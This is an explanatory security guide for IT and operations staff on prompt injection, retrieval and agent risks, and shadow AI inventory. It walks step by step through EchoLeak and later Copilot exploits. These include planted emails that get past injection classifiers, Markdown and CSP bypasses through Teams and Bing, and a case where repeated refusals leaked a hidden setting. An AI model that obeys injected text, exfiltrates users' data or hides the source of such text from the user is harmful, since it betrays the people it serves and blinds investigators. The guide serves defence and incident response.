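# Security risks of LLM applications, retrieval pipelines and AI agents: a guide for IT and operations staff

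## What an LLM application is made of and why text can steer it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing and then train it further to follow requests in ordinary language, such as "summarise this report". On its own, the model has no mailbox and cannot open files or sign in to anything. Products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude are LLM applications. Each combines a model with ordinary software that collects text for it, shows its output to people and, increasingly, carries out actions specified in the output.

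Much of what can go wrong in an LLM application will be familiar to administrators, such as accounts with more access than they need, leaked credentials and logs that nobody reads. Prompt injection is less familiar. It occurs when text that the model was only meant to process, such as a supplier's email, changes what the application does. SC Media reported that prompt injection kept first place in the 2026 list of LLM application risks from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project.

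### The parts and how they connect

The central component of an LLM application is the model. Its only input is the context window, which contains all the text the model sees for one answer, whoever wrote it. Many models also accept images or sound, which are placed in the context window too. The model's output is more text. An ordinary program, which developers often call the orchestrator, connects the model to everything else. It fills the context window before each answer and processes the text the model returns.

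The context window holds text from several sources. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, usually comes first, followed by the user's request. If the application uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the orchestrator searches a document store and adds the passages it finds. It may also add memory, which consists of notes the assistant saved in earlier sessions. Many applications also have tools, which are functions the model can call to send mail, query a database or run code. The result of each call is added to the context window as text, which the model also reads.

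The model's output goes to an interface, often a browser page that displays links and images. Sometimes the output is a request to use a tool, and the orchestrator makes the call. An agent is an application that chooses and carries out a series of such actions. Connectors are standing links between the application and other services, and have their own permissions. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to AI applications through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Each search and tool call runs under the identity of the user or a service account and should be logged.

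### One request, from prompt to log

Suppose an employee in purchasing opens Outlook and asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise this week's supplier mail. The employee has signed in with an ordinary work account, and according to Microsoft, Copilot applies the same multifactor authentication and conditional access rules as the rest of Microsoft 365. So far the context window needs to contain only the employee's request and Microsoft's standing instructions.

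Copilot then searches for the mail, a step Microsoft calls grounding. It searches through Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to access a Microsoft 365 customer's mail, files and chats, and gets back only items the employee has permission to open. Those permissions can cover more than the employee has in mind. Copilot can also read any shared mailbox to which the signed-in user has delegate access, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) points out. A shared purchasing mailbox, for example, accepts mail from anyone who has the address.

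Outsiders' text enters at this step, when the orchestrator combines the emails with the request and the standing instructions and sends everything to the model. The context window now contains text written by Microsoft, the employee, and everyone who wrote to those mailboxes this week. Outsiders probably wrote most of it. If web search is on, the orchestrator may also add text from public web pages. The identity is still the employee's, because the system used the employee's permissions for everything it retrieved.

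The model writes the summary and Copilot displays it. If the employee had also asked for a reply to a supplier, a person would have had to start or approve sending it. Microsoft requires this for actions that change content or move it outside.

Each Copilot chat leaves an audit record. Microsoft's list of the fields in it includes the user, the time, the application in which the chat took place, the model, any use of web search, and a reference to each mail or file that Copilot opened. Each opened item can carry a flag for a suspected injection. The record identifies the prompt and the answer only by number. CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026) warns administrators that a search of the audit log shows that a conversation took place and which files were involved, but not the wording. The wording is stored in a hidden folder of the employee's mailbox, which compliance administrators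 can search with eDiscovery tools. Microsoft can also display the wording in Purview, its compliance portal.

An analyst who opens only the audit log will therefore see that the employee's Copilot read a certain mail on Tuesday morning, but not what Copilot wrote afterwards. The record names the employee. To find out who wrote the mail, the analyst has to look up its identifier and open it.

### Why the model has no dependable boundary

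Security staff who are new to prompt injection usually compare it to SQL injection. Simon Willison, a software developer who has collected dozens of prompt injection cases on his weblog, recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he named it after SQL injection because both involve mixing trusted and untrusted text. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. If a carelessly written web form pastes a visitor's input straight into a database command, a visitor can change the command by typing a fragment of SQL instead of a name.

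Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes the command with a blank in it, and the database parses the command before it processes the visitor's text. It then treats that text only as a value for the blank. Even if the visitor types valid SQL, the database will store or compare it but never run it.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argues that the comparison does harm if it leads people to expect the same fix. His example is a recruitment system that asks a model to score a CV and pastes the CV below the request. A candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it has turned data into an instruction, just as the visitor to the web form did. But the model has no separate slot for the CV. The system prompt, request and CV form a single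 sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), and the model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. He concludes that there may never be a full mitigation for prompt injection like the one parameterised queries provide for SQL injection.

Developers mark the sections of a chat model's input with role labels, which distinguish the system prompt, the user's words, the model's own reasoning and tool results. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how strongly these labels affect a model's internal activity. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained small classifiers, called probes, on the resulting activity. Because only the labels differed, the probes could learn only the effect of a label. The researchers then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, passages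 of the model's own reasoning scored an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The score was 83% with all labels removed, and 85% again with the entire conversation labelled as the user's words. The scores depended on the style of the passage and hardly at all on its label.

That detailed trace comes from one fairly small model, though the same researchers found the pattern in others. They also found that, across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70% when they measured the most.

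A more general argument comes from Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. A model turns every token into a list of numbers, by the same table whether the token came from the operator or from a stranger. Imagine an observer who sees only the model's internal numbers for a piece of text and has to guess whether the text was trusted or untrusted, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate that any method can reach is

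P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text lie: 0 if they look identical, 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.98, even the best possible guesser is wrong once in a hundred times. For single words some overlap is certain, because "please" has the same numbers in a system prompt as in a supplier's mail. For the deeper layers, where the model has mixed each word with its surroundings, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove it. Nor does the formula give the size of the error in any real product. Their argument explains why a guarantee is missing better than it predicts how often attacks succeed.

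The theorem's exemptions are more useful in practice. The theorem does not apply where a separate program outside the model decides whether to allow a tool call or a change to memory. Such a program can enforce a rule whatever the model has read. Delimiters, role labels and written warnings inside the text cannot do this, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates them as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

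Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not fully protect an agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data containing no instructions can still corrupt an agent's work by affecting the values the agent passes to its tools. For example, if an email gives a false bank account number for a real supplier, an agent that prepares payments may copy that number.

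Current models have become very good at resisting known attacks, but an attack still has some chance of succeeding, and an attacker can keep trying. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in the summer of 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in Claude Code, its coding agent, running with automatic safety checks. Willison welcomed the figure and asked for independent confirmation. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that within weeks a researcher who designed his own attack succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of tries.

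### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model do something its operator did not intend. In a direct injection, the user of the application writes that text. In an indirect injection, according to Microsoft (2025), someone else plants it in material that the victim's assistant will process, such as an email, a shared document, a web page or the result of a tool call. The attacker can hide the text, for example in white letters on a white background, but unhidden text in a plain text file also works.

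A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model past the rules its maker gave it, typically to obtain content it would otherwise refuse to write. Willison strictly separates jailbreaks from prompt injection because developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss both, seeing an embarrassing answer as the model maker's problem. In practice, jailbreaking and direct injection overlap, since in both the user is trying to get the system to ignore its instructions. The delivery firm DPD switched off its customer-service bot in January 2024 after customers found that it would swear on request, which could count as either.

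It helps to distinguish indirect injection from direct injection and jailbreaks when reading alerts, because the account in the log belongs to the victim, who may only have asked for a summary. In the other two cases, it belongs to the person who made the attempt. Microsoft's audit record attaches a jailbreak flag to the user's prompt and an injection flag to the mail or file that Copilot opened. The injection flag is called XPIA, for "cross-prompt injection attack", and Microsoft calls the direct kind UPIA, for "user prompt injection attack".

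### The confused deputy

An employee's copilot can read purchasing department files that an outsider cannot. If the outsider emails the department and the email gets the copilot to look something up and pass it on, the copilot has become a confused deputy, which is a trusted program tricked into using its own access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. The problem is much older than LLMs, and programmers can usually fix it by making the deputy check the rights of whoever sent the request. David C argues that an LLM cannot do this check reliably because it cannot establish which part of its context window a request came from. He calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit what it can do.

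The pattern also determines how bad an incident can get. Microsoft stresses that a successful attack on Copilot can reach only what the user can. That may be very little for a new employee, but it is a great deal for a finance director or an administrator whose account has collected ten years of group memberships. An assistant that can take actions can spread the damage further. If it can send mail on its own, an injection can make it send phishing links to colleagues, and those messages pass the usual checks against forged senders because they come from the user's account.

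David C relays a design rule from an exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista, that when an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. If the rule were applied literally, the copilot in the example would lose access to the employee's files as soon as it opened an outsider's mail. Few office products work like that, largely because customers buy them to combine mail with files.

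### Willison's three-part test

Willison's test is a quicker way to sort systems, and it requires no knowledge of the model. He asks whether an application has access to private data, whether it takes in untrusted content, and whether it can communicate externally in a way that could send data out. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta, and an application with all three fails the test. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content to have the model fetch the private data and send it to someone who should not have it, which security staff call exfiltration.

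The first example is an assistant that reads incoming mail, can search the employee's files, and shows its answers on a page that loads images from any web address. The mailbox and the files are private data, and anyone who knows the mail address can send untrusted content. The images give the data a way out, which people tend to miss. Microsoft describes how an injected instruction can make the model write an image link whose address contains the stolen text. The employee's browser then requests the image to display it, which sends the address to the attacker's server without the employee clicking anything. This assistant fails the test, as did Microsoft 365 Copilot before Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers disclosed in June 2025.

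A narrower system could do the same job. The orchestrator fetches one week of mail from the supplier folder and gives it to a model that has no tools or web access, and the interface shows plain text without images or working links. The system still handles private data and untrusted content, but the model has no channel to the outside, so it passes. A hostile email could still distort the summary, for instance by making the model leave out a rival's offer, but it could not get the rest of the folder sent to the attacker.

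Willison thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three to remove, since an assistant that reads neither private data nor outside text is not much use in an office. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that became available in June 2026. It restricts outgoing network requests but is not designed to keep injections from reaching the model.

Anyone applying the test has to look carefully for all three elements. Private data includes memory. In July 2026 Willison described an attack, since blocked, in which the researcher Ayush Paul extracted a user's name, home city and employer from Claude's memory through the sequence of web addresses Claude visited. Features that look internal can also send data out. In May 2026 researchers found that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send mail to the user's own inbox without approval, and that opening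 such a message could load an image from an outside server.

The test covers only data theft. Willison (2025) acknowledges this in *New prompt injection papers* and, on this point, prefers a variant from Meta that also counts the ability to change things. An agent that can delete records or approve invoices may do serious damage without sending any data out.

### Where the exposure lies

Each part of an LLM application has a rough counterpart among the controls that IT departments already run. Microsoft has extended one of these controls, its mail filter Defender for Office 365, which since July 2026 has checked incoming messages for prompt injections. According to Office 365 for IT Pros, it quarantines what it finds as high-confidence phishing. Like any mail filter, it will miss some, and it does not inspect the web pages or tool results that reach a model by other routes. The other matches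 in the table are looser, but they show which team probably already has the right habits.

| Exposure point | What can go wrong | Nearest familiar control |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A user pastes in confidential data or tries to override the operator's instructions | Acceptable-use rules; data loss prevention (DLP), which detects or blocks sensitive data leaving approved places |
| Retrieved text | A mail, file or web page carries an outsider's instructions | Mail filtering; control over who can write to shared folders |
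| Memory | A planted note comes back in every later session | Checks of start-up items and scheduled tasks |
| Tools | The model calls a function that sends, deletes or pays | Application allow-lists; approval of changes |
| Output display | An image or link carries data to an outside server | Blocking of remote images in mail; web proxy rules |
| Credentials | An OAuth token, which lets one application act in another without a password, opens more than the task needs | Least privilege: only the access a task needs, for only as long as it needs it |
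| Logs | Records lack the wording, or hold it where too many people can read it | Retention periods and access rules for security logs |

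## Finding the assistants, agents and AI services in use

Administrators can apply Willison's test only to systems they know about. Staff open personal chat accounts, departments build automations without telling IT, and suppliers add AI features to software the company already pays for. Security vendors call unapproved AI use "shadow AI". Okta, which sells sign-in software, reported in its survey *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) that 90% of executives were confident that their organisation could see its AI tools, while 52% of employees admitted to using AI tools without approval.

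The IT department can make a first inventory without a new product, because it usually holds most of the records it needs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to manage AI security within the frameworks they already use.

### Where each kind shows up

Approved copilots are easy to find, because administrators can identify their users from the licence list and single sign-on logs. AI features inside existing software are harder to find. They add no new sign-in and often no new domain, so a meeting tool that starts writing summaries looks the same in the proxy log as before. Administrators can find these features by checking the product's admin settings and the supplier's release notes and list of subcontractors, which may include a newly added model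 provider.

Personal chat accounts show up in DNS and proxy logs. Netskope, which sells web filtering, points out that people using ChatGPT in a browser connect to chatgpt.com, while programs connect to api.openai.com. If a finance laptop connects to api.openai.com, the traffic probably comes from a script or an installed tool. In Netskope's data, 70% of organisations had traffic to that address.

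A work email address does not prove that the company manages the account. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* found that 14.4% of AI conversations under corporate identities ran on personal plans. An employee who signs up with a work address and a separate password leaves nothing in the single sign-on log. The provider's confirmation email does appear in the mail log, where administrators can search for it by sender.

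If the employee instead clicks "Sign in with Microsoft" or "Sign in with Google", the identity system records the application and the permissions it received. Sorting this OAuth consent list by permission helps show which applications to review first. An application that can read all of the user's mail needs an owner today, while one that can read only the user's name can wait.

Coding and desktop agents appear in endpoint records as running processes, installed programs and code editor extensions. Their configuration files, usually in the user's home folder or the project folder, often name the model and any MCP servers the agent uses. Cyberhaven's *AI Risk Report 2026* (2026) divided AI use at 222 companies into web applications, endpoint applications and agents. A team that reads only web logs would miss much of the use of endpoint applications and agents. A model that runs entirely on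 the laptop is likely to appear only in endpoint records.

Automations that business users build without code can run in a supplier's cloud even when the builder's laptop is off. The automation platform's admin centre lists them, and the consent list shows what access they hold. Cloud bills reveal custom applications that use rented models. Netskope found that 33% of organisations used OpenAI models through Microsoft Azure, 27% used Amazon Bedrock and 10% used Google Vertex AI. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) warns that the non-human identities such systems use can be hard to inventory.

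| Record | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth consent list | Services connected to work mail, files or calendars, with their permissions | Accounts with their own password; text that staff paste by hand |
| Single sign-on logs | Who uses approved services, and when | Personal accounts; automations that run without a new sign-in |
| DNS logs | Which devices look up AI domains | The account and the content; phones on mobile data |
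| Proxy logs | Web addresses and upload sizes; with decryption, sometimes the account | Devices off the network; applications exempt from decryption |
| Endpoint process and extension lists | Desktop agents, coding tools, browser extensions | Unmanaged devices; agents that run in the cloud |
| Configuration files | The model, folders and tool servers an agent is set up to use | Settings held in the cloud; what the agent actually did |
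| Expense claims | Subscriptions staff paid for themselves | Free accounts |
| Cloud bills | Models rented through a cloud provider | The purpose; AI bundled into other subscriptions |

The consent list and sign-on logs are the best place to start because each entry names a person. Endpoint lists come next, then the DNS log for whatever remains unexplained. After that, it is worth asking each department what it uses, with a promise that nobody will get into trouble for answering.

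The first pass will find most of the users but not most of the applications. In Akamai's data, the four most popular AI applications were each used by more than 20% of an organisation's staff on average. Those ranked below tenth were each used by less than 5%, and the thirtieth by almost nobody. Rarely used applications can still hold sensitive data, as when a transcription site with three users has every recording of a board meeting.

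### Browser extensions that capture chats

Encryption protects a chat on its way to the provider, but a browser extension with access to the page can read the text before encryption and after decryption, even if the user is signed in to a company account.

OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two Chrome extensions that copied a legitimate AI sidebar and added a hidden function to steal conversations from ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The sidebar worked as expected, so users had little reason to suspect it. According to The Hacker News (2026), the extensions asked for consent to collect "anonymous" analytics, then uploaded the conversations and the addresses of all open tabs every 30 minutes. CyberInsider reported that uninstalling one extension opened a page recommending the other.

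CyberInsider also reported Koi Security's finding that free VPN extensions with more than 8 million downloads had captured AI chats since July 2025. The browser stores had marked them as "Featured", so a store's badge is poor evidence of safety. G DATA (2026) named Urban VPN and two AI assistants among the extensions that steal chats. In July 2026 the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал reported that a prompt-writing aid with about 100,000 users had taken chats from nine AI platforms (*Шпион в браузере*, 2026).

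Network logs may contain traces of browser extensions that copy AI chats. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) examined a "ChatGPT Ad Blocker" extension that sent copies of chat pages to a private Discord channel. Uploads to Discord from a payroll computer are worth investigating, as are uploads to an unfamiliar server every half hour. The list of installed extensions is more dependable than the logs, and searching it by store ID is safer than searching by name, because names are easy to copy.

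Permissions can help staff decide which extensions to review first. Akamai found that about 73% of AI extensions requested high or critical permissions. About 42% asked to run scripts in web pages, compared with 15% of all extensions. A legitimate AI sidebar may need the same permission, so requesting it does not prove that an extension steals data. Almost 18% of users in companies with 1,000 to 2,500 employees had an AI extension, compared with just under 10% in larger companies.

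The simplest control is a browser policy that allows approved extension IDs and blocks the rest. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a newer risk that this policy also reduces, in which an extension manipulates the assistant built into the browser. An approved extension can turn malicious after an update or a sale, so each approval needs a review date. When administrators find a chat-stealing extension, they should treat every chat the user opened while it was installed as disclosed, and change any password or key that appeared in those chats.

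### Confidential data that staff paste in

Most people who put company data into an unapproved service are trying to get their work done. The acting head of the US cyber security agency CISA uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. Politico's *Trump’s acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files* (2026), citing four officials, reported that the uploads set off several automated security warnings. After such an upload, the company depends on the provider's rules for retention, training and access, which may differ between personal and business plans.

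Netskope counted an average of 223 cases a month per organisation in which staff broke data rules while using AI applications. Source code accounted for 42%, regulated data such as health or financial records for 32%, and intellectual property for 16%. Code often contains working passwords and keys, which an administrator can change, but a pasted customer list is harder to recover from. Netskope thinks the true number is higher because half of organisations had no enforceable data protection rules for AI applications.

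Data loss prevention (DLP) can miss prompts even where rules exist. According to Akamai, traditional DLP looks for known files and fixed patterns, while employees type fragments over a long conversation. Unlike a card number, a paragraph describing an unannounced merger usually doesn't match a pattern.

The text may also reach companies other than the chat provider. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) used an instrumented browser to audit the websites of 42 AI chat platforms, including specialist ones for health, law and education. They found that 21 sent conversation titles to third-party trackers and nine sent the user's prompts word for word. Many also sent the user's email address, which lets a tracker link the conversation to a person. Even a title alone can reveal sensitive information, such as "Redundancy plan for Leeds office".

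### How common unapproved use is, and what it costs

Measurements of real traffic are better evidence than surveys, although the companies that publish them usually sell products to address the problems they report. Netskope analysed anonymised data from its customers between October 2024 and October 2025. The share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share with company-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%. About 9% of users switched between the two, up from 4%.

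Akamai's 2026 figures come from browser data collected by LayerX, a security firm it bought. They show that 47% of workplace AI conversations took place under personal identities. Netskope's figure is also 47%, but this is a coincidence because Netskope counted people and Akamai counted conversations. Including conversations that used a work email address on a personal plan, about 55% of those Akamai counted took place outside company licences.

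Verizon's 2026 breach report gives a higher figure. National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes the report as finding that 67% of users reached AI services from company devices through non-corporate accounts, and that 45% of employees used AI regularly, authorised or not. According to LayerX, the sample was 858,440 DLP events involving generative AI tools. Some sources, including LayerX's own page, give the 45% as the share of staff using unapproved AI, but the quoted wording covers approved use too.

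Surveys can reveal behaviour that company equipment doesn't record. In November 2025, Sapio Research surveyed 2,000 people in Britain and the United States for BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data theft. Rowe reports in *Risks of ‘Shadow AI’* that 34% admitted using free versions of tools their company had approved. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* describes a Cybernews survey of more than 1,000 US employees, in which 59% of all respondents and 93% of executives and senior managers used AI tools without approval. It may therefore be a mistake to begin an inventory with junior staff.

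The usual source for costs is an annual study by the Ponemon Institute, published by IBM, which sells security products. IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) covered 600 organisations and found that a high level of shadow AI added $670,000 to the average cost of a breach. The study gave a separate figure for the cost of a shadow AI incident, about $200,000 above the average according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*, but people often quote the $670,000 instead.

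The 2026 edition of IBM's report studied 602 breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) puts the average cost of a shadow AI incident at $5.39 million, about $400,000 more than the average breach. The share of organisations reporting such incidents rose from 20% to 43%. All of these organisations had suffered a breach, so 43% is not the risk for an ordinary company. The study also does not establish that shadow AI caused the extra cost, since a company that cannot see its AI tools may well be slow to notice other security problems.

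### Blocking and offering an alternative

Blocking limits the use of AI applications in the traffic it covers. Netskope found that 90% of organisations blocked at least some AI applications. The number of AI applications it tracked grew fivefold in a year, to more than 1,600, but the number used by the average organisation rose only from six to eight. Netskope cannot count what employees do on their own phones, so some of the blocked use may have moved there.

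A default block doesn't cover people who have been granted exceptions. In the CISA case, IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it blocked ChatGPT by default but its acting director had an authorised temporary exception. Exceptions tend to go to senior people, who also handle the most sensitive documents. An exception should therefore come with an expiry date and stricter DLP rules.

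The case for an approved alternative rests on Netskope's figures, in which personal accounts declined as managed ones spread. This fits the finding that staff turn to other tools when the approved one falls short, though it does not prove that managed accounts caused the decline. The 34% using free versions of approved tools may simply lack a licence, which is cheap to fix. Most organisations will do best to provide a good approved assistant first, then block services with no business purpose and link to the approved one on the block page. But services that expose data in ways the company cannot accept should be blocked at once.

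### What to record for each system

Each system needs an entry that an analyst can use during an overnight incident. The examples below describe the purchasing department's copilot and a fictional invoice agent that someone in accounts built on an automation platform.

| Field | Microsoft 365 Copilot in purchasing | Invoice agent in accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of purchasing; IT runs the service | Head of accounts; the builder is the technical contact |
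| Identity used | Each employee's own account | The builder's account, through an OAuth token |
| Data reachable | Everything the employee can open, including the shared purchasing mailbox | Invoice mailbox, supplier folder, supplier records |
| Outside content read | Suppliers' mail, shared files, web pages if search is on | Every incoming invoice and attachment |
| Actions possible | Drafts mail and documents; a person approves sending | Changes supplier records, prepares payments, sends replies |
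| Outbound routes | Web searches, links in answers, approved mail | Mail to any address; calls to the model provider |
| Log location | Purview audit log; wording in the employee's mailbox | Run history on the automation platform |
| Off switch | Remove the user's licence | Stop the automation, then revoke its token |

The data, outside content and outbound fields correspond to the three parts of Willison's test, which the invoice agent fails. The agent's use of its builder's account is also a problem. If the builder leaves and IT closes the account, invoice processing may stop. If IT keeps the account open, the agent keeps the builder's access with nobody supervising it. A dedicated account with narrower rights would solve both problems, although how narrow they should be is a separate decision.

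The owner should be someone who can accept the risk and agree to switch the system off. An analyst should test the off switch once, because stopping an automation does not necessarily revoke the token it used. If nobody knows what belongs in a field, the entry should contain "unknown" and a date for finding out.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a trusted registry of agents that ties each identity to an authorised role, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent not listed. A company making its first inventory should leave that last step until the end, because it may otherwise break an important automation that nobody had registered. Checking the registry each month against new OAuth consents, new extensions and new lines on the cloud bill is a manageable start.

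## Assistants that read mail, files and web pages

The purchasing department's copilot reads mail from strangers, has an employee's access to files, and shows its answers on a page that can contact other servers. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, found a way to use this combination to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by email. The attack, which they called EchoLeak, was zero-click, meaning it needed no click or other mistake by the victim.

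The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* lists EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) at 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft deployed the full fix on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

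### EchoLeak step by step

The attack began with an ordinary-looking email with no attachment or malware. Microsoft's XPIA classifier was meant to catch indirect injections before they reached the model, but Aim Labs got past it by writing the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient, without mentioning AI or Copilot.

The email had no effect until Copilot retrieved it, so the attacker had to make retrieval likely. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes the method. The email contained several passages, each introduced as a guide to a common office topic, such as onboarding or leave of absence, and followed by the attacker's instructions. When an employee asked Copilot about leave, its search could retrieve the matching passage and place it in the context window next to internal documents.

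The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive item in its context, including earlier messages in the chat, and add it to the end of a web address in its answer. Copilot's permission checks could not prevent this, because the employee was allowed to see all the data involved.

Microsoft's next defence was a filter on Copilot's answer. Copilot writes in Markdown, a simple notation that the chat page turns into headings, links and images. In Markdown, a link's address can directly follow the link text, or the text can carry a label and the address can appear further down. The filter removed outside links written the first way but missed labelled ones, so the attacker could already steal data if the employee clicked a labelled link.

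The filter had the same gap for images, so the browser could send the stolen text out in an image address as soon as it displayed the answer, without the user clicking anything.

The last obstacle was the content security policy (CSP) on Copilot's page, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images and other material. The attacker's domain was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams domain was, and a service on that domain would forward a request to any address it was given. The image address therefore pointed to Teams and contained both the attacker's address and the stolen text. The attacker could then read the text in their web server's log.

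Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, add that the request could reach the attacker from either Microsoft's servers or the victim's internet address. If Microsoft's servers made the final request, an investigator would find only a visit to Teams in the company's proxy log.

The email also included an instruction to its "recipient" never to mention it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left the email out of its answer. At most, the employee might have noticed a broken image. The sources shown in an answer may be incomplete, so an analyst should start from the audit record of what Copilot opened.

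Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. It worked on a real product, but nobody has identified a victim, and Reddy and Gujral relied on published material without repeating the attack. EchoLeak is good evidence that an outsider could get through several defences in a row, but it doesn't show how often criminals attempt such attacks.

### Four findings from 2026

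Researchers published four more sets of Copilot flaws between June and December 2026. Varonis, a data security company, found two of them and described them in *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) and *CoSnitch* (Varonis, 2026). Rubrik, another security vendor, published another in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026). Cato Networks disclosed the newest on 3 December in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). Cato bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the same team found both EchoLeak and ReLeak.

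| Finding | Trigger | Way out | Fix date | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchLeak (June) | One click on a genuine Microsoft link | An image request that Bing passes on | Early June 2026 | None, according to Microsoft |
| CoSnitch (August) | One click on a Copilot link; for altered memory, a request to summarise a hostile page | A web address that Copilot fetches | 18 August 2026 | None seen by Varonis |
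| ChatMate (August) | A question about a hostile document | Code that escapes the sandbox and gives the attacker continuing control | June 2026 | A researchers' demonstration |
| ReLeak: code (December) | An ordinary question that retrieves a hostile email | Code that gets around the sandbox's network block | 17 September 2026 | None known to Cato |
| ReLeak: files (December) | The same | A link in a document that Copilot creates | 11 November 2026 | None known to Cato |
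| ReLeak: images (December) | The same | An image request that Bing passes on | 15 November 2026 | None known to Cato |

Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* gives the fix date for SearchLeak, and Callahan gives the month for ChatMate. The three ReLeak dates come from Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026) and match those in AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

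Unlike the others, CoSnitch affected Copilot Personal, the consumer product. United Nations University notes that this chain did not affect the enterprise version. It still concerns IT departments because an employee can connect a work calendar or mailbox to a personal assistant.

Severity scores are a poor guide to these flaws. Microsoft rated SearchLeak "critical" but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, in the medium range. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported a score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, though The Next Web found that Microsoft and the database both gave 6.5. The Next Web attributes the 6.5 to the attack requiring a click, but that click exposed everything Copilot could search in the user's mailbox, calendar and files. A team that reads only advisories scoring 7 or more could have missed the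 flaw.

### How the attacker's text gets in

ReLeak began the same way as EchoLeak. The attacker sent an email, and Copilot retrieved it later when the victim asked an ordinary work question. "Zero-click" can be misleading here, because somebody still has to use the assistant. But training can't stop staff from asking normal questions, and the email can sit unread until someone asks one that retrieves it. Faisal reports that Microsoft's injection protections failed to block any of the three chains, and quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made."

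The SearchLeak attack used a link to Copilot's enterprise search page. Like many search pages, it accepted a query inside the web address so that people could share or bookmark a search. But Copilot treated the query as instructions as well as search terms, so a victim who clicked the link would start a search of their own mailbox with a prompt written by the attacker.

This route gets around two common checks. The link led to a genuine Microsoft domain, so a filter that checks links by domain would probably let it through. The hostile text arrived as the user's own query, so if the link came by Slack or WhatsApp, a filter that scans incoming mail for injections would have missed it.

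In CoSnitch, the link contained an extra, undocumented setting that ran the prompt as soon as the page loaded. The prompt kept running until it finished, even if the victim closed the tab immediately. Varonis found the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why automatic execution was impossible. Each refusal came with a technical explanation, and one of them named the setting. For this reason, the system prompt and help text of an in-house assistant should not contain details of internal safeguards that would be useful to an attacker.

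ChatMate began with a document containing hidden text. If an employee asked Copilot about the document, the chat would look normal while the hidden instructions started a chain of further steps. Employees would find this trigger harder to avoid than any of the other three except unread mail, because asking questions about documents is one of Copilot's main uses.

### Trusted domains that pass data on

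EchoLeak sent stolen data out through Teams, and two attacks in 2026 sent it out through Bing. SearchLeak also exploited timing. Microsoft's software put Copilot's finished answer inside a code block, so that the browser would show any image tag as harmless text. But the browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so the browser had already requested the image by the time the code block appeared.

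The image address pointed to Bing, which Copilot's content security policy allowed. For Bing's search-by-image feature, Bing's servers fetch whatever image address they receive, so they fetched the attacker's address, with the stolen text in it. This type of flaw is called server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an outsider gets a trusted server to make a request the outsider has chosen.

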